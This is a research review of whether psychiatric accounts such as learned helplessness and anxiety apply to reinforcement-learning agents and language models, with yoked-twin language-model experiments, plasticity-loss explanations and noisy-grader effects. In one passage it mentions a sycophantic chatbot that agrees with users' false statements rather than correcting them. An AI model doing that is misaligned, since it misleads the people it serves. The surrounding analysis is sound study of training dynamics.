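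A second experiment did not give the models a belief. The models could agree with a user's false statement or correct it, and the researchers varied how often each answer was rewarded. As predicted, the models mostly corrected the user when only correction was rewarded more than half the time, and they switched answers most when neither was. This is better evidence, but a learner without a world model would show a similar pattern if it repeated an answer after a reward and switched after none. It would switch on 80% of turns when each answer was rewarded 20% of the time, and on 20% of turns when each was rewarded 80% of the time.

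### Ordinary reasons to stop trying

Machine learning has at least three explanations for an agent that gives up, and none of them requires a belief about control. The simplest is collapsed exploration, in which reward training lowers the probability of actions that did badly until the agent hardly ever takes them and so rarely finds out that they would now do well.

Take an agent that decides only whether to try, and let π be its probability of trying. Under the standard policy-gradient rule, the average change in log(π/(1 − π)) per update is

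step size × π(1 − π) × A

where A is how much better trying is than doing nothing. With the same numbers as in the Beta example, A is −0.2 without control and 0.7 with it. At π = 0.01, the agent learns about 25 times more slowly than at π = 0.5. The table follows an agent that starts out trying half of the time, with a step size of 0.1.

| Updates without control | Chance of trying afterwards | Updates with control until it tries half of the time again |
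|---|---|---|
| About 660 | 10% | About 190 |
| About 5,400 | 1% | About 1,500 |
| About 51,000 | 0.1% | About 14,000 |

This agent's recovery takes two-sevenths as long as the uncontrollable phase, however long that phase was. The counting rule predicts much the same, but this agent has no estimate of control. So the experiment that would distinguish the counting rule from Rigoli and colleagues' rule wouldn't show whether an agent has a belief about control or a collapsed policy.

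Designers often counter the collapse by adding a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective, but the problem persists. *METTA* (2026) reports that one existing agent tended to keep exploring in similar ways, while another, which maintains an explicit belief about its task, improved slowly. This was probably because rare rewards gave the second agent little evidence until it happened to succeed. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats exploration together with the second explanation, loss of plasticity.

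*SingularClip* (2026) describes three mechanisms by which a network can lose plasticity. Some neurons become dormant, meaning almost no input activates them. Gradients built up on earlier tasks can conflict with the updates required for the current task. In networks with normalization layers, which rescale signals, the weights tend to grow during training, so each update has less effect. If the overall size of the weights quadruples, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter.

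According to *AltNet* (2025), nobody knows the underlying cause of plasticity loss, and *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) criticizes existing remedies for leaving it unexplained. Some remedies still work well. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large networks with many connections left out largely avoid the problem, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found less of it when tasks change gradually. Dormant neurons are the best-known warning sign, but they are not always a good guide. In *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025), resetting them failed to restore learning in a newer type of agent.

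The experiments in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) may be the most relevant, because they added random noise to agents' actions, which weakens control, as well as to their observations. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but help preserve it in easier ones. In the most difficult settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than lost plasticity. So weaker control could harm or help later learning for reasons that have nothing to do with beliefs.

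The remaining explanation is primacy bias, in which early experience counts for too much. Schulz and Scheuber cite work by Nikishin and colleagues, whose agents overfitted to early experience and then learned the rest of their task worse. Replay is one possible cause. Many agents store their experience and train repeatedly on random samples of it. If the store keeps everything, early experience is used more often because it has been there longer. By the end of a run of 100,000 steps, an agent will have trained on an experience from step 1,000 between six and seven times as often as on one from step 50,000. An agent whose early experience was uncontrollable will therefore keep learning from it long after control has returned.

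In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that what agents had come to value in a first stage of training could keep them from valuing something new in a second. They consider this consistent with Nikishin and colleagues' work.

Schulz and Scheuber's distinction between losing an ability and changing a disposition helps separate some of these explanations. An agent that has lost plasticity should be slow to learn many things, including tasks in which it must act. An agent held back by a belief could still learn well if it tried, but so could an agent whose exploration has collapsed, which makes collapsed exploration the hardest alternative to rule out.

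### Could the prior be about goals instead?

All of these explanations, including the belief about control, concern agents that stop trying or stop learning, and the CoinRun agent did neither. Any sensible estimate of its assumed control would be high, and correct. An agent that had learned to find coins anywhere would get the same estimate, so assumed control can't explain why the two agents pursue different things. Adding Huys and colleagues' reward sensitivity, β, doesn't help, because in their model the experimenter decides what counts as reward, and the CoinRun agent's mistake was about what counts as reward.

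A defender of the borrowed models could reply that their hierarchical form matters more than their subject. Suppose the learner starts with a prior about what earns reward, giving an 80% chance to reaching the wall and a 20% chance to getting the coin. In the original training levels, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well, so after a million levels the chances are still 80% and 20%. As with helplessness, the learner reasons soundly from unrepresentative experience.

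The hierarchical model explains why the failure happens, but it overestimates how much an agent learns from rare levels. If one level in a thousand had its coin away from the wall, an ideal reasoner would meet about 100 such levels in 100,000. The first time it reached the wall and got nothing, it would know that the wall wasn't the goal. Ordinary training, however, raises the average score, and by Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, levels that are rare enough need not change the policy at all. The model would need a further assumption about how little networks learn from rare evidence, and that assumption would then provide most of the explanation.

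A network can hold something like a belief about goals. In another task used by Kuo and colleagues, a cart has to reach a hidden goal at one of two points on a track, and a noisy reward signal indicates roughly how far away the goal is. That agent encounters both possible goals in training and receives rewards as it moves, whereas the CoinRun agent's original training never included a level that distinguished the coin from the wall, and the agent was no longer learning during the test. So its habit didn't survive by keeping the agent from evidence against it, as a self-confirming belief does.

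The sycophantic chatbot in Xu and colleagues' example comes closer. It is active and competent, it pursues agreement instead of truth, and its false world model persists because it rarely corrects anyone. Self-confirming beliefs can therefore sustain wrong goals while training continues. But that explanation doesn't involve control, and the theory behind it comes from economics.

Psychiatry contributes little if the prior is about goals rather than control. Bayesian statistics already had the ideas of priors and unrepresentative samples. Psychiatry and its animal experiments mostly added methods specific to control, such as the yoked design and the tasks that separate expecting to fail from not wanting the reward. Brown and Young predict agents' goals from a few latent variables, but they were inspired by an older psychological theory of how animals learn associations rather than by psychiatry.

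Abramson and colleagues' revision may have the most to offer here because it ties how widely people generalize a failure to what they blame for it. One could similarly say that the CoinRun agent credited the wall for its rewards when it should have credited the coin. But people can be asked what they blame, whereas a researcher would have to infer what a network credited from the same behaviour the theory was supposed to predict.

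## Does training without control harm a language model's later learning?

Even if a trained network has nothing that works as a belief about control, an experimenter can take control away during training and see what changes afterwards. Schulz did this in November 2026 with pairs of identical language models. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while its twin got those same rewards whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new task. The copies that had control earlier learned it faster, but their twins did about as well as copies that had received no rewards, so lack of control did little or no harm in the closest test so far.

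### Twins that really are identical

Using identical copies of a model removes a bias in the yoked design that Russell Church pointed out in 1964. The bias arises because the two animals in a pair differ. Suppose half of all animals need 10 shocks to learn a response and the other half need 30. An animal with control gets shocks until it has learned, and its yoked partner gets the same number. With random pairing, a quarter of the yoked animals need 30 shocks but get only 10, so they fail to learn. Another quarter need 10 and get 30, but the extra 20 don't help them. The animals with control therefore do better on average, even though having control did not itself improve their learning.

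Cormier (1974) tested how much this bias matters in experiments that trained 228 rabbits to blink. After matching partners beforehand and yoking rabbits to themselves, Cormier concluded that the bias caused the difference between rabbits with and without control. Other yoked experiments might have the same fault, but some comparisons don't. For example, the rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex did worse than other rats even though both groups could end their shocks.

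Some experimenters now compare each animal with itself instead of pairing it with another. *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning* (2026) recorded when each mouse received shocks at one lever and replayed those timings to the same mouse at another lever. But a mouse may be more tired or wary the second time. Copies of a language model start out identical, and after that only their rewards and the random choice of their answers, which favours neither copy, can make them differ.

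### A game with two buttons

Schulz trained 37.7 million of the roughly 0.6 billion weights in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model played a text game in which it answered A or B twice and received a reward only after the second answer. Before the main experiment, Schulz had taught it to answer BA (B first, then A) in this game and AB in a second game.

Each copy then went through 64 training updates, with eight plays per update. For the copy with control, BA earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and any other answer earned it with probability 0.1. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order. Both copies also received a penalty of 0.2 whenever they started with B, to imitate the effort of pressing a panel. An update made an answer more likely if its reward minus any penalty was above the average for the other seven plays, and less likely if it was below. Every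 update also included the same practice at the second game.

The copies with control answered BA in 4,039 of their 4,096 plays, so they won about 89% of the time, and so did their twins. The average net rewards were therefore roughly as follows:

| Answer | Copy with control | Yoked twin |
|---|---|---|
| BA | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| BB | −0.10 | 0.69 |
| AA or AB | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The yoked copies mostly learned to avoid the penalty, answering BA only 634 times and AA 2,369 times. They resembled the dogs that stopped pressing useless panels, but avoiding the penalty was the right thing to do, and they ended up with more points than their twins. Helplessness would mean doing badly later, when they had control again.

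Schulz carried only the weights over to the later test, clearing the prompt and resetting the optimizer, whose running averages affect the next updates. Schulz also put the weights on a common scale, because two networks that give identical answers can learn at different speeds if their weights differ in size.

The test game used X and Y instead of A and B. Each copy trained on it in four separate runs of up to 32 updates, one run for each possible sequence. Performance was a copy's expected reward minus its expected cost. A copy's gain was its average performance after training began minus its performance beforehand, so that a higher starting performance would not count as learning.

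The copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their twins, where a point is 0.01 of expected net reward (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16). The difference was positive in all eight pairs, which gives p = 0.0078, the lowest value that eight pairs can produce on this test. After 16 updates, both kinds of copy were close to the maximum, so control sped up learning without affecting how well the copies did in the end.

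Practice could explain some of this, since the advantage was largest, at 5.39 points, for the sequence that had earned rewards before. But the copies with control also learned faster when the target was the same letter twice. On those two targets, they began 2.36 and 0.88 points behind in their probability of giving the right sequence, and were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead four updates later.

Schulz also prepared eight new starting models and ran three pairs from each. The advantage was positive for all eight and averaged 3.02 points (2.47 to 3.57). With four starting models of Qwen3-1.7B, which is about three times the size, it averaged 3.90 points.

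The exception was the reverse of the rewarded sequence, where the advantage across the eight new starting models was only 0.61 points and could well be zero (−0.52 to 1.82). All the copies had less left to learn because they had kept practising that sequence in the second game, but the same was true of the first eight pairs, whose advantage was at least 3.27 points on every target. Some of the original result on reversal therefore probably came from one particular starting model. This is unfortunate because reversal is the target on which a habit of answering BA can't help.

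### Did control help, or did its absence hurt?

The original theory of helplessness and research on loss of plasticity both gave good reasons to expect harm to the yoked copies. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that even models trained on ordinary text can lose their ability to adapt to new data. Larger models keep this ability for longer, but with diminishing returns. The yoked copies' rewards had no stable relation to their answers, which is close to the worst case described in the plasticity research.

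To find out, Schulz trained reference copies on the second game but gave them no rewards in the first. These copies and a further set of pairs started from the same eight new models.

| Comparison | Difference in gain, in points | 95% interval | Starting models with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With control, against yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 | 8 of 8 |
| With control, against no rewards | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 | 8 of 8 |
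| Yoked, against no rewards | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 | 6 of 8 |

If anything, the yoked copies learned slightly faster than the reference copies. The interval excludes harm greater than 0.22 points. The advantage therefore comes mostly from having control, which fits the default-passivity account of the animal experiments better than it fits the original theory.

This evidence against harm is limited. The yoked copies learned to avoid the penalty, which was also useful in the test game, and this may have hidden some damage from the meaningless rewards. Training also lasted only 64 updates, and networks usually lose plasticity over much longer periods.

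The dogs of 1967 showed almost the reverse pattern, since lack of control harmed them but control did not clearly help. Schulz leaves open whether animals can also benefit from earlier control, compared with animals that had no such experience. It seems that they can, even when the brain is not involved.

*Metaplasticity and behavior* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments on rats with severed spinal cords. Rats with control received a shock to one leg whenever they extended it, and they learned to keep it bent. Yoked rats got the same shocks regardless of their leg's position. All the rats then had control over the shocks.

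| Subjects | Earlier control, compared with no exposure | Earlier lack of control, compared with no exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | About the same | Much worse |
| Rats with severed spinal cords | Learned faster | Failed to learn |
| Copies of a language model | Learned faster | About the same |

The rats with earlier control may have learned faster partly because they were relearning the same response, though they also learned faster with their other leg. The yoked rats failed to learn even though they moved their legs a lot and repeatedly experienced the link between leg position and shock. So their failure didn't come from giving up, and it presumably didn't come from a general belief about control either, because a piece of spinal cord wouldn't have one.

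Their impairment seems to have more to do with pain. Six minutes of computer-timed shocks with no partner involved produced it, and so did an irritant on one paw. A drug that blocks a receptor needed for pain sensitization prevented it. A language model has no pain pathways to sensitize, which may be why the yoked copies were harmed so little.

### Same answers, different rewards

Control also changed what the copies practised, which could have produced most of the benefit. Schulz tested this by training more copies on the answers that copies with control had given, in the same order but without the individual rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control, so practising the right answers reproduced about 88% of the benefit.

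A second experiment therefore fixed the answers in advance. Both copies in a pair trained on the same sequences in the same order, and no answer carried a penalty. In each update, two of the eight plays had the answer BA. One copy always earned a reward of 1 on those two plays, while its twin earned the same reward on two plays drawn without regard to the answers. Neither copy chose its answers, but the first still had control in the sense that its rewards depended on them.

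The update rule pushes each play's answer up or down by that play's reward minus the average reward of the other seven plays. A rewarded play therefore pushes by 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, and an unrewarded one by 0 − 2/7 = −2/7. In the copy with control, both BA plays pushed by +6/7 every time. In its twin, a BA play pushed by +6/7 with probability 1/4 and by −2/7 with probability 3/4, which averages to zero. Over 64 updates, training moved the copy with control steadily towards BA, while its twin shifted back and forth with no consistent direction.

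The new task was less like the old one this time. It required three answers in a row, with three options for each, and used a new format and new symbols. Training now consisted of showing the copies the correct sequence. Over the first eight updates, the probability of giving that sequence rose by 8.67 points more (7.71 to 9.45) in the copies with control than in those without it. The copies with control had the larger rise in all 16 pairs.

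The size of this effect is hard to interpret because the copies with control began 2.92 points ahead. Schulz subtracted this difference, but a probability that starts higher can also rise faster. With the same small increase in log-odds, a probability of 7% rises about 1.7 times as much as one of 4%. All 16 pairs also came from a single starting model. And since the experiment compared the paired copies only with each other, it can't show whether the steady rewards helped one copy or the random ones harmed the other.

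An older experiment with yoked agents found serious harm, but of a different kind. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) had one agent play Atari video games while a passive agent trained on the same data in the same order. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment in which pairs of kittens saw the same things, but only one kitten in each pair controlled where they went. Only that kitten's vision developed properly.

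The passive agents mostly failed to learn the games. Even when a passive agent began with the weights of a skilled player and trained on that player's games, it soon got worse at all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this to overgeneralization. The passive agent sees few examples of the actions the active agent avoids, so it has to estimate their values from those of other actions. If an estimate is slightly too high, the agent may choose a terrible action. An agent that plays for itself gets the poor result and corrects the estimate. When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the problem shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

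The passive agent's failure is nearly the opposite of helplessness, because it does badly by trying actions it should have avoided. Ostrovski and colleagues also measured performance on the yoked task itself, whereas Schulz measured later learning. Unlike the yoked language model's data, the passive agent's data showed which actions earned rewards.

### Forecasting the advantage from the weights

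Schulz could predict which twin would learn faster in the first experiment before either had trained on the new game. The method relies on the fact that when a network's weights change only a little, its outputs change roughly in proportion. For a single output z and a single weight w,

z ≈ z₀ + J(w − w₀)

where z₀ and w₀ are the values before training, and J measures how strongly the output responds to the weight. Suppose training tries to raise z with ordinary gradient steps of size η. Each step changes w by ηJ and therefore changes z by ηJ². If two copies give the same answers now but J is twice as large in one of them, that copy will learn four times as fast. An evaluation of their current answers would not reveal this.

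A real copy has millions of trained weights and several outputs, so J becomes a large table of numbers, the Jacobian. Schulz built a linear approximation of each copy from its starting answers and its Jacobian, simulated the 32 updates of the test, and saved the predictions before training the copies on the new game. Over the first eight updates, the predictions were off by an average of 0.51 points. The predicted advantages on the four targets were 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the real advantages were 3.27 to 5.39.

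The stand-ins also helped show where the advantage came from. The predicted advantage nearly vanished (−1.44 to 0.38 points) when both twins had the starting model's Jacobian but kept their own starting answers, and it reversed when the twins exchanged Jacobians. The copies with control evidently learned faster because each training step moved their answers more effectively, though nobody has explained how the rewards caused this.

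In one respect, this fits the strong form of the psychiatric proposal, since it measures something hidden in a model and correctly predicts how the model will learn. But it comes from the mathematics of neural networks and doesn't use control, beliefs or priors. Psychiatry contributed only the design of the experiment.

### Is control what matters?

Schulz acknowledges that the advantage may come from updates that keep pushing in the same direction, with or without control. The copies that merely practised the right answers support this. They received no rewards for individual plays, so they had no rewards to control, but their training pushed almost entirely towards BA and gave them most of the benefit. Schulz and Scheuber likewise say that a study has to rule out ordinary effects of training, including rewards that make later updates easier or harder.

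Rewards that ignore the answers can also push a model steadily in one direction. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards have improved one family of language models at mathematics, with less consistent results in others. One disputed explanation is that a common training algorithm limits its updates unevenly, favouring what the model already tends to do. A copy trained this way would have no control over its rewards but might still move steadily. If it later learned as fast as a copy with control, the notion of control would not help explain the effect of training on later learning.

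The experiments also reveal little about giving up, because the tests measured how fast the copies learned, not whether they kept trying. In the first test, Schulz calculated the expected reward from the probabilities of all the possible answers, so a copy could learn about an answer it would almost never give. In the second, the training supplied the right answer. Even a copy that firmly believed its answers made no difference would therefore have received evidence against that belief.

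No one ran a told copy either (an untrained copy that only reads about the training history), so Schulz and Scheuber rate the result as untested against that alternative. The evidence comes from two small models playing button games, with rewards for a rule they already followed. These limits don't cast doubt on the difference in learning speed, but that difference is far from enough to show anything like a helpless agent.

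### What a noisy grader might do

Training may accidentally weaken the link between a model's answers and its rewards. Developers often train language models with automatic graders, which make mistakes. A judge model may score the same answer differently on two readings, or a program may fail a test for reasons unrelated to its code. Schulz suggests that the less a model's rewards depend on its answers, the more slowly it will learn whatever it is trained on next. If so, the harm from a noisy grader would appear only when developers tried to correct the model or adapt it to something else.

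Existing research mostly concerns the task the model is currently learning, where random grading errors do surprisingly little damage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that such errors mainly slow learning down, though they can also lower final accuracy when training is limited. In a simple model, the strength of the learning signal is

1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

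If both shares are 10%, 80% of the signal is left. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and sometimes inverted all the test results for a group of answers. Inverting them 20% of the time lowered performance late in training by less than 1 percentage point on average, and inverting them 30% of the time lowered it by about 2 points, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses.

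The hypothesis about later learning is plausible but untested. The second experiment compared only the two extremes, rewards that always followed the answers and rewards that never did. In the first experiment, the rewards for copies with control were already as noisy as those from a grader that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, and those copies still benefited. If later learning depends on steady updates, moderate random noise might do it little harm. For example, inverting 30% of the groups still leaves the average push in the right direction, at 40% of its normal strength.

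Schulz proposes a direct test in a real training run, which would randomly reassign the rewards for a growing share of the prompts and then measure how fast the models learn something new. Comparing the models' scores after the first round, before the new learning starts, wouldn't be enough, because in the button game the copies that went on to learn faster sometimes had lower scores at that point.

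## What do other reports of helpless or disordered agents show?

Schulz's language models learned at different speeds, but none of them gave up. Other researchers, often using psychiatric terms, have described agents that sit still in traps, avoid harmless routes or fail to switch off a noise. But an agent can behave like a helpless person for reasons unrelated to the process a psychiatric model describes. In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed a standard for telling the difference.

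### What a claim of helplessness has to establish

According to Schulz and Scheuber, saying that an agent is helpless in the way a person can be involves three claims: that the agent's history changed it, that only a process shared with people explains the change, and that this process fits one account of the condition in people and not its rivals.

To meet the cause criterion, a study has to compare the agent with an identical copy that didn't go through the same history. The study should also establish whether the agent lost an ability or kept its abilities and behaved differently, because a questionnaire score can't distinguish the two. And it should report whether the change persists after the context is cleared. Psychiatrists faced a similar question in 1958, when Connell described 42 people whose psychosis on amphetamine looked just like paranoid schizophrenia. When experimenters later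 produced the psychosis in volunteers, it cleared up within days of stopping the drug. Diagnostic manuals still distinguish a disorder from the effects of a substance partly by whether the symptoms last.

Under the alternatives criterion, researchers must exclude other explanations for an agent's apparent helplessness or disorder. Clinical neuropsychologists do this when someone scores badly on a memory test, since the person may have been distracted or may not have tried. For a language model, the most troublesome alternative is extrapolation, in which the model reproduces descriptions of people in that state from its training text. The model may also be playing a character, or training may have damaged it in some general way.

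Schulz and Scheuber illustrate the correspondence criterion with the rats whose prefrontal cortex was silenced. Decades of ordinary shock experiments hadn't shown whether the original theory or the default-passivity account was right, because both predicted the same behaviour. A study of an agent needs an intervention like the silencing, where the rival accounts predict different results.

### Was GPT-4 anxious?

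Schulz and Scheuber applied part of their standard to a well-known study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, which gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 normally scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. After it read about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or an ambush, its score rose into the high range. A relaxation text then lowered the score partway. Ben-Zion and colleagues took the drop as an effect of the relaxation exercise, but anyone who has read about trauma and relaxation could have guessed the same pattern.

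The forecast test measures how easily the result could have been guessed. Researchers show the same texts to language models from other developers and ask them to predict the score, once for a person who has read the texts and once for a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes for a person. When asked, all three said they didn't know the study. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an anxious model from one that continues a text in the usual way. GPT-4 could still have had something like anxiety, because an anxious model would have given the same answers.

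Two results didn't fit the forecasts. In the original experiment, GPT-4's score also fell after it read a vacuum-cleaner manual meant to be neutral, but this didn't happen again when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber see this as a reason to examine that model's internals, but not as evidence that it had been anxious.

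The forecast test works only when the agent reads something that another model can also read. If the change is in the weights, Schulz and Scheuber recommend using a told copy. This is the model as it was before training, with the training examples or a description of the training history in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading about the training was enough to produce the change. Otherwise, the training had an effect that the description couldn't reproduce. Researchers first have to check on a separate task that the copy can use such a description, because a small model may not be able to.

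Comparing the trained model with a copy that was only told about the experience gives weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because reading about an experience and being trained on it may have different effects. The comparison also can't rule out that the rewards strengthened a character the model had learned from text. To rule that out, Schulz and Scheuber suggest repeating the training on a model that has never seen language and so has no such character.

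How a state came about also matters, because the same response can have different origins. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by being shocked after seeing it, by watching someone else be shocked, or by being told that shocks would come. All three groups reacted alike when they could see the face, but when it appeared too briefly to notice consciously, the people who had only been told about the shocks no longer reacted. An agent that has experienced failures might differ in the same way from one that has only read about failure.

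### Disorders built into the reward

The largest set of experiments used agents that had never seen any text, so extrapolation isn't a concern. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to move around small grid worlds and imitated seven disorders, six by changing the reward and one, impulsivity, by lowering γ. For anxiety, the agent lost points whenever it could see a threat:

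penalty per step = w × (threats in view / all threats)

Prasad made the anxiety worse by raising w. The test offered two goals at the same distance. The more valuable one lay behind a corridor lined with lava, and the other was worth 15% as much but had an open approach. Ordinary agents chose the risky goal 73% of the time. As the penalty increased, this fell to 43%, 20%, 10% and finally 0%, though the agents still reached a goal.

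This comparison slightly overstates the fall, because the anxious agents also received extra inputs about their situation that the ordinary agents lacked. Agents with those inputs but no penalty chose the risky goal 53% of the time, which is the fairer baseline.

An agent that loses points for seeing lava will obviously avoid lava, and Prasad concedes that results of this type only show that the settings work. One check ruled out that any penalty of that size would have made the agents avoid the risky route. When Prasad scrambled the penalties so they no longer depended on the threats in view, agents avoided the risky route at most 20% of the time. These agents could do little about their penalties but still pursued the better goal. However, Prasad never moved them to a task where they had more control, so this wasn't a test of helplessness.

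What happened when Prasad removed the settings is more interesting. The most severely affected agents continued training, either with the disorder's setting in place or without it:

| Disorder | Measure | Setting kept | Setting removed | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 | – |
| Compulsive checking | Checking rate | 0.23 | 0.00 | – |
| Addiction | Time spent on the drug tile | 0.68 | 0.00 | – |
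| Depression | Share of actions that moved the agent forward | 0.00 | 0.20 | – |
| Anxiety | Choice of the risky goal | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Choice of the short route past the trauma | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Impulsivity | Choice of the larger, more distant reward | 0.11 | 0.00 | – |

Mania, checking and addiction disappeared once they were no longer rewarded. Most of the anxious agents kept taking the safe route, which still led to a goal, so they never found out that the other route no longer carried a penalty. Offering them a reward at the feared goal didn't help, since they never went there. Prasad then penalized the safe route, as a therapist might stop a patient from avoiding what they fear, and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. With this treatment, 14 of 15 anxious agents recovered and stayed recovered, compared with 1 of 5 when Prasad only removed the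 setting.

This is good evidence that a false lesson can persist in a trained agent by preventing the experience that would correct it, and that forcing the agent to try can correct the lesson. The helplessness models predict both results, but so does collapsed exploration, and nothing suggests that these agents estimated how much control they had. The anxious agents had plenty of control throughout, because their movements determined whether they saw a threat.

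The depressed agents are closer to helplessness. They lost points for every step forward, and at the two highest settings they stopped moving. That may have been the right decision if walking to the goal would have lost them more points than the goal was worth. After Prasad removed the penalty, they moved forward on 20% of actions, compared with 81% for healthy agents. Prasad reports no exposure treatment for them, although it would have been the most relevant treatment here.

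The depression and addiction settings had similar effects in a three-dimensional world where the agents saw raw images. The anxiety setting had no effect there, because even healthy agents always avoided the threat. Prasad grounds each setting in a psychiatric theory or concept but doesn't test it against a rival. Prasad also acknowledges that nobody has validated the labels against data from people or animals.

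### Agents in traps and among threats

*The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) uses a setup closer to the shuttle box. Its agents enter a trap where, for a long time, every action earns nothing or a punishment, though there may be a way out to a large reward. An ordinary agent learns low values for every action there and settles on doing nothing. Rewarding it for seeking surprises doesn't solve this, because a predictable trap soon stops being surprising.

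Shahid's solution adds a network that reads the agent's recent history and outputs a helplessness score h between 0 and 1. Another number, c, stands for the agent's sense of control. The system combines them as

effective helplessness = h × (1 − c)

When this passes a threshold inside the trap, the system overrides the agent and makes it take a small action, such as turning five degrees left. The system then pushes c towards 1, and c decays from there. If h stays at 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and c loses 10% per step, the system can intervene again after about ten steps. Shahid reports that agents with this system escaped faster than both a standard agent and curiosity-driven agents.

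However, Shahid trains the network to predict how much punishment is coming, so the score h doesn't measure control. An agent that loses a point whatever it does gets the same score as one that loses a point because it keeps choosing the wrong action when a harmless one is available, although only the first lacks control. The sense of control c doesn't measure control either, since it rises whenever the system intervenes, even if the small action changes nothing.

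The designer also marks out the trap in advance, which gives the agent information that a standard agent doesn't have and may account for some of the faster escapes. Schulz and Scheuber point out that Shahid compared agents of different designs, not identical agents with and without experience of the trap. So the study shows a way to get agents moving again, but it can't show that a lack of control made them stop. It also doesn't help to choose between accounts of helplessness, because Shahid models the system on the brain circuit behind the default-passivity account but has a network learn helplessness from experience, which is closer to the original theory.

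*Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (Hu, 2026) simulates childhood adversity with agents that meet threats, prey and possible allies, and learn how each action affects their physical condition and social standing. Some agents value dominating others, and some value caring for them. On a scale of 0 to 100, threat strength was 20 to 40 in the mild condition, 40 to 60 in the moderate one and 80 to 100 in the harsh one.

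Dominance-seeking agents were helpless 15.2% of the time under harsh adversity, but never under mild or moderate adversity. Caring agents were never helpless. This behaviour was partly built in, although the paper describes it as emergent, because "learned helplessness" is one of the actions on the agents' list. An agent picks it when it expects every other action to turn out too badly. The simulation can show how often agents pick this action, but Hu defined it beforehand.

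The harsh condition also made the threats much more damaging, so it doesn't isolate the effect of lacking control, as a yoked group would have. The agents were also never moved somewhere safer to test whether they would start acting again. If fighting or fleeing from an overwhelming threat only makes things worse, refusing to act may be sensible and isn't a failure to use available control.

In a follow-up with 1,000 runs of dominance-seeking agents in the harsh condition, about 70% of the runs formed a vulnerable group that was helpless 20% of the time on average, while the rest were helpless only 0.43% of the time. Hu attributes the split to the random order of early events. In the counting model of control, order can also matter if early failures stop an agent from trying. Developers who train one agent and find no problem may therefore have been lucky, although Hu's agents are so unlike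 language models that we can infer little about real training runs from the size of the split.

### Helplessness in words

Language models can imitate a helplessness experiment quite precisely. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, had Llama-3-70B play the students in a classic study. Each simulated student first heard ten noises, which a button either could or couldn't stop. In the test there were 18 more noises, and turning a knob would stop them. The researchers tried several versions of the agent, adding modules for emotions, for imagining situations or for reflecting on oneself:

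| | Failures after noise they couldn't stop | After noise they could stop | With no earlier noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 13% | 11% |
| Plain agent | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| With emotions | 55% | 7% | 4% |
| With imagined situations | 11% | 4% | 14% |
| With self-reflection | 61% | 5% | 7% |
| Full version | 53% | 11% | 7% |

The table corrects what must be a labelling mistake in the paper, whose results list the high failure rates under the group that could stop the noise. This contradicts the paper's summary of the original experiment. The paper also gives the full version's failure rate as 55% in the text but 53% in the detailed results.

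The plain agent's result is the most informative. It heard the same noises and had the same useless button but didn't become helpless, so failing to control the noise wasn't enough to cause helplessness. Helplessness appeared only with modules that track the agent's mood or have it reflect on its character. These modules presumably add descriptions of its mood or character to the prompt. If the prompt describes the agent as sad and feeling powerless, the model can easily predict what such a person would do next.

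Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to the emotion module, arguing that accumulated bad feelings reduced the agents' motivation. But the version with self-reflection, apparently without that module, failed even more often. The researchers also told some agents that stopping the noise was a matter of chance, which is very nearly the belief the experiment was meant to induce. The agents' results closely matched people's, but the experiment is famous, and Llama's training data may well have included descriptions of it. A forecast test would be easy to run here.

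*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* looks for disorder in the models' internal activity. It uses a theory that mental illness is a network of symptoms that keep one another going. For example, guilt lowers a person's mood, and low mood brings more guilt. In each of twelve language models, the researchers identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to twelve symptoms of depression and mania, and amplified one pattern at a time.

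The models answered the same 30 questions in each of 50 rounds. When answering a question, a model could see only its answers to the other 29 from the round before. When the researchers amplified a symptom for 25 rounds, related symptoms became active, and many stayed active after the amplification stopped. Depressive symptoms mostly activated one another, and so did manic ones.

This persistence only partly resembles a lasting disorder, because the weights never changed and each round's input included the model's own earlier gloomy answers. Deleting those answers would presumably have ended the episode. A forecasting model that read them might also have predicted more gloomy answers.

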